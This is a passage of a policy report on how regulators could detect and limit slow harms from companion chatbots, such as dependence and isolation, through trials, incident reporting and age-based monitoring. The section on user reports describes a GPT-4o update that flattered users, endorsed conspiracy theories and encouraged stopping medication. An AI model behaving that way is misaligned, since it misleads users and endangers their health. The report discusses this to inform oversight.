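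Developers of the most advanced models have further duties, which they can meet by following a voluntary code of practice. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits signatories to assessing serious large-scale risks before release, monitoring the model afterwards, and reviewing their safety framework at least once a year. Each signatory writes and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk, so in effect each company chooses its own margin.

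The code applies to few companies and fits slow harms poorly. Its chairs assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, according to their statement in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The legal definition of systemic risk, which Emergo by UL quotes, covers harm to public health only when the risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. A chatbot doesn't need to be especially capable to make someone dependent on it. Every signatory must consider four risks: mass-casualty weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Manipulation overlaps with gradual change of belief, but a company will consider the other slow harms only if it identifies them itself.

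Signatories also report serious incidents. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives the deadline as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days for serious harm to a person's health. These deadlines work for a suicide or a power cut, but a year of growing isolation may never produce a reportable incident.

### The United States

California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, regulates companion chatbots. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if they might otherwise be misled. They must also have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts and, every three hours, remind users they know to be minors to take a break. From July 2027, they must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. New York also requires reminders and a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts.

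Referral counts are hard to interpret. If a company made 10,000 referrals one year and 20,000 the next, it might have twice as many users, better detection or more users in crisis. If the company also reported its number of users, the state could calculate a rate. To learn whether the chatbot caused any of the crises, the state would still need a comparison group.

People harmed by a violation of SB 243 can sue, but lawsuits are a poor way to control a modest slow harm. If a chatbot raises the risk of depression by 30 percent, then of every 130 users who become depressed, 100 would have become depressed anyway, and the chance that the chatbot caused any particular case is about 23 percent. Civil plaintiffs generally have to show that the defendant more likely than not caused their harm, so most of these users would probably lose, even if the chatbot had harmed hundreds of thousands of people.

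The FDA can require an AI product's maker to provide outcome data only if the product is a medical device, which depends largely on whether the maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The agency could require a controlled trial of a chatbot sold as a treatment for depression, but usually not of the same chatbot sold as a friend. It can also order studies of some devices after release, and it can approve a plan for changes to an AI model in advance. Such a plan could include an upper-bound rule, but the FDA's advisers did not propose a limit when they discussed a chatbot for depression in 2025.

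Congress has concentrated on the most advanced models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, and the draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

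Requiring AI systems to be approved before release would give an American regulator the kind of power the FDA has over drugs. But a harm that takes a year to appear won't show up in tests before release, so the regulator would also need the power to require long studies afterwards. The GUARD Act, which senators introduced in October 2025, would instead ban companion chatbots for minors. A ban would protect children from slow harms without anyone measuring those harms, but it would also remove any benefits and leave adults unprotected.

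| Rule | Outcome data | Comparison group | Numerical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA diabetes guidance, 2008 to 2020 | Heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths | Yes | 1.8, then 1.3 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Performance data | Not required | None for slow harm |
| EU Digital Services Act, very large platforms | Yearly assessment of harm to well-being | Not required | None |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents and other monitoring | Not required | Each company sets its own criteria |
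| California's SB 243 | Number of crisis referrals | Not required | None |
| FDA rules for medical devices | Depends on the device | Depends on the device | None yet for mental-health chatbots |

### What companies have promised

Most leading Western developers, though not Meta, have signed the EU code's safety chapter, which commits them to some monitoring after release. OpenAI has added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests, but those tests score the model's replies rather than effects on users. Anthropic's Clio system groups Claude conversations by subject to find unexpected uses. It could show that more people are talking to Claude about loneliness, but not whether Claude is making them lonelier.

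None of these companies appears to have promised to follow users for a year alongside a comparison group, or to withdraw a feature if a harm exceeds a stated level. They have little commercial reason to, because a long study costs money and might show that a popular feature hurts people.

### The argument over an "FDA for AI"

That lack of incentive is the best argument for FDA-style regulation. AI Now cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. The diabetes trials support this, since companies had collected far less data on heart attacks before the FDA asked for it.

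AI Now also collects earlier calls for regulation of this kind. Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg and Stuart Russell proposed drug-style trials for algorithms, with triggers to determine which need close review. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license the most capable systems and could revoke their licences. Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* compares complex algorithms to drugs, since both can be useful before anyone fully understands how they work.

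Critics fear that requiring approval would slow useful products and protect large companies. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson called it a recipe for "technological stagnation". AI Now, which takes no position on whether AI needs a new agency, accepts part of this criticism. It acknowledges that the FDA's hurdles have reduced competition between drug companies, that staff move between the agency and the industry, and that funding reviews through company fees gives companies leverage.

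The worry about small companies is justified. Testing the invented check-in feature against a 1.3 limit would take about 15,300 users, so a start-up with 10,000 users couldn't run the test. Even if all of them took part and answered, they would produce about 400 cases, only enough to exclude a ratio of about 1.38 with 90 percent power. OpenAI could recruit the whole sample from a tiny fraction of its users.

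A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring the second stage only once a product has, say, a million users. A feature that causes 1.2 extra cases of dependence per 100 users would cause 120 among 10,000 users and 12,000 among a million. The risk to each person is the same, so small companies should still have to respond to warning signs. But a small company that can't afford a trial could first grow large enough to pay for one.

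Delay is less of a concern with a two-stage rule than with full approval before launch. In the check-in example, nearly everyone could have the feature after six months. That is still a long time in AI, and people who would benefit would have to wait. The wait would be hard to justify for a small change that couldn't plausibly cause serious harm.

AI Now makes two recommendations that would improve such a rule. It recommends regulating applications rather than general-purpose models, because nobody can list in advance every harm a general-purpose model might cause. But a regulator can ask a specific question about morning messages from a companion chatbot. AI Now also recommends evaluating benefits along with safety. The FDA could tolerate some uncertainty about heart attacks because companies had shown that their drugs lowered blood sugar. If a chatbot company can't show that a feature helps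 anyone, even 1 extra case per 100 users is hard to defend.

The American government can already take a model off the market. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026). AI Now's 2024 claim that AI companies faced no gate to the market is therefore out of date for the most capable models. But this power covers exports and provides no way to measure slow harm to users.

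### What user reports can catch

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes starting instead with reports of bad experiences from anyone affected by a particular AI product. An administrator would look for patterns across the reports and act on any it found. The administrator could be the AI company, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body such as a government agency or charity.

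Their model is VAERS, the system through which Americans report health problems after vaccination. A single report proves little, but an unusual number of reports about one vaccine and one condition prompts an investigation. Early in the Covid-19 vaccination campaign, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Later analysis of VAERS reports helped show that the extra risk was concentrated in younger men.

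Reports can reveal a harm much faster than a trial can. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it excessively agreeable. Users posted examples in which it endorsed conspiracy theories or encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI's tests had missed the problem, but the company reversed the update after about a week, when a six-month trial would barely have started. Reports can also reveal harms that nobody thought to measure, as the diabetes trials did with amputations.

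However, the GPT-4o problem was sudden, obvious and easy to share. At about the same time, people on Reddit were describing relatives who had developed spiritual delusions during weeks of conversations with ChatGPT. Dai and colleagues found no comparable public response from OpenAI. They suggest one reason was that Reddit presents individual stories, whereas likes and reposts on Twitter had shown how many people shared the complaint about GPT-4o. Relatives should also be able to file reports, since a person with a delusion may not recognise it.

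Slow harms are especially easy to miss. Someone who gradually sees less of their friends may not blame a chatbot, so a lack of reports is weak evidence of safety.

### Why reports don't give a risk ratio

The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = users × share of users harmed × share of harmed users who report it

Without the other two figures, nobody can work out the share harmed. Two invented chatbots show how misleading the raw count can be:

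| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Which looks worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of dependence | 300 | 100 | A, by 3 to 1 |
| Users | 30 million | 5 million | |
| Reports per million users | 10 | 20 | B, by 2 to 1 |
| Harmed users who report | 1 in 400 | 1 in 100 | |
| Harmed users per 1,000 | 4 | 2 | A, by 2 to 1 |

The company can supply the number of users. The reporting rate is harder to find, and it changes with press coverage, the design of the form and organised campaigns. Even the last row doesn't give the risk ratio for using a chatbot, because some of these people would have become lonely or dependent on something else without it, and Chatbot A may attract more isolated people.

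Drug regulators partly get around the missing numbers by comparing the share of each product's reports that mention a given problem. If 6 percent of the reports about one product mention insomnia, compared with 2 percent for similar products, the ratio of 3 is a reason to investigate. It is not a risk ratio, though, because a product that draws many complaints about something else, such as billing, will have a lower percentage for insomnia even if it causes insomnia in just as many people.

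Dai and colleagues accept that reports are one-sided and that estimating how common a problem is requires usage data. In their own study of a ChatGPT forum, they found that posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, companionship or emotional support increased substantially after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. Someone watching the forum could have noticed this almost immediately, but could not have told from the posts how many users did this or whether GPT-4o was the cause.

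Someone must also have a reason to act on the reports. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to reply, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that grew out of the complaints as a whole. The FairFare project collected pay data from ride-share drivers and calculated average pay, and its figures contributed to new legislation. An AI company that runs its own reporting system can fix a problem quickly, but it can also ignore the reports or keep them secret. An outside group has more freedom to publish but may run out of money.

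### Monitoring by age

An average can hide harm to one age group. In their October proposal, *The Watchtower Imperative*, Williams and Scurrell (2026) argue that developers implicitly test AI systems for a typical adult. They divide life into six stages and list five factors that affect how a system's behaviour turns into harm: how well people understand what the system is, how easily they can stop using it, whether they are still learning the skill they hand over to it, how much authority they have to act on its mistakes, and how likely it is to replace human company.

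Williams and Scurrell judge that four of the five characteristics create elevated risk for people over 65, more than at any other stage of life, yet most existing protections are for children. This is a useful warning, but they describe the characteristics as hypotheses that still need testing. For example, nobody has established that people lose more by handing over a skill they are still learning.

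Under their plan, simulated users of different ages would test a system continuously, and specialists such as child psychologists and experts on ageing would investigate the problems that turned up. Monitors would also compare real users against a separate baseline for each age group, because a sudden rise in session length might be harmless among adults but a sign of dependence among teenagers. The evaluators would have to be financially independent of the developer. They would refer findings to the company and regulators according to severity, so a single grave case could count for more than many minor ones.

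Williams and Scurrell set no numerical margin. A baseline taken from existing users would also miss harm the product had caused from the start. If teenagers were already dependent on a chatbot when monitoring began, their dependence would look normal. To avoid this, each age group would need its own holdback group.

Running a separate 1.3 test in each of six age groups would take a lot of users. If each test has 90 percent power, a harmless product has only a 53 percent chance of passing all six. Raising that chance to 90 percent takes about 960 events per group, or roughly 144,000 users in total at a base rate of 4 percent, compared with 15,300 for a single test. A large company could manage that, while a smaller one could test everyone together, set alarms for each age group, and run separate tests only for the groups most likely to be harmed.

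### Who holds the data and sets the margin

The company knows who used which version of a product and when, while health services and outside researchers would hold most of the evidence of harm. If the company deletes its records of who was in a holdback group, nobody can reconstruct the comparison later. The AI Office can order companies to keep relevant data and give the Office access to their systems. American regulators have no general power of this kind over companion chatbots.

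Companies shouldn't choose the margin, because a looser one is easier to pass and cheaper to test. A regulator could ask the company for the base rate, hold a public hearing on how many extra cases people would tolerate, and fix the margin before the study begins. The FDA's 2008 panel had a similar discussion, but the agency never explained its choice of margin.

The regulator also needs the power to act when a company has too little data to pass the upper-bound test. If it could intervene only after proving harm, it would have to leave the product alone in that case. It could instead let the company add new users only if the product passes the test.

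### What happens after a failure

The mildest response is a warning, which works better for drugs than it would for chatbots. Doctors read a drug's warnings and decide whether to prescribe it. AI Now describes doctors and insurers as a second line of defence when the FDA isn't strict enough. Someone who downloads a companion app has no such adviser. Schools, employers and app stores could fill part of this role, but only if they could see the study's results.

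Restrictions offer more protection. A company could turn a feature off by default, stop offering it to new users or limit it to adults, as the FDA limited tofacitinib to patients for whom other drugs had failed. Age limits work only if the company can tell how old its users are.

Rollback, or returning to an earlier version, is an option drug regulators don't have. It worked quickly for GPT-4o because the fault was new and the previous version was still available. If researchers discover a slow harm after a year, the company may have replaced the model several times by then, and the earlier versions may have caused the same harm. Turning off a single feature, such as the morning messages, would often be more practical.

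Withdrawing a whole chatbot can hurt the people a rule is meant to protect, especially those who depend on it most. Unless the danger is immediate, a regulator should allow a gradual withdrawal and require the company to help users find other support. Withdrawal may not work at all for models whose weights anyone can download, because people can keep running the copies they already have after the developer stops distributing the model.
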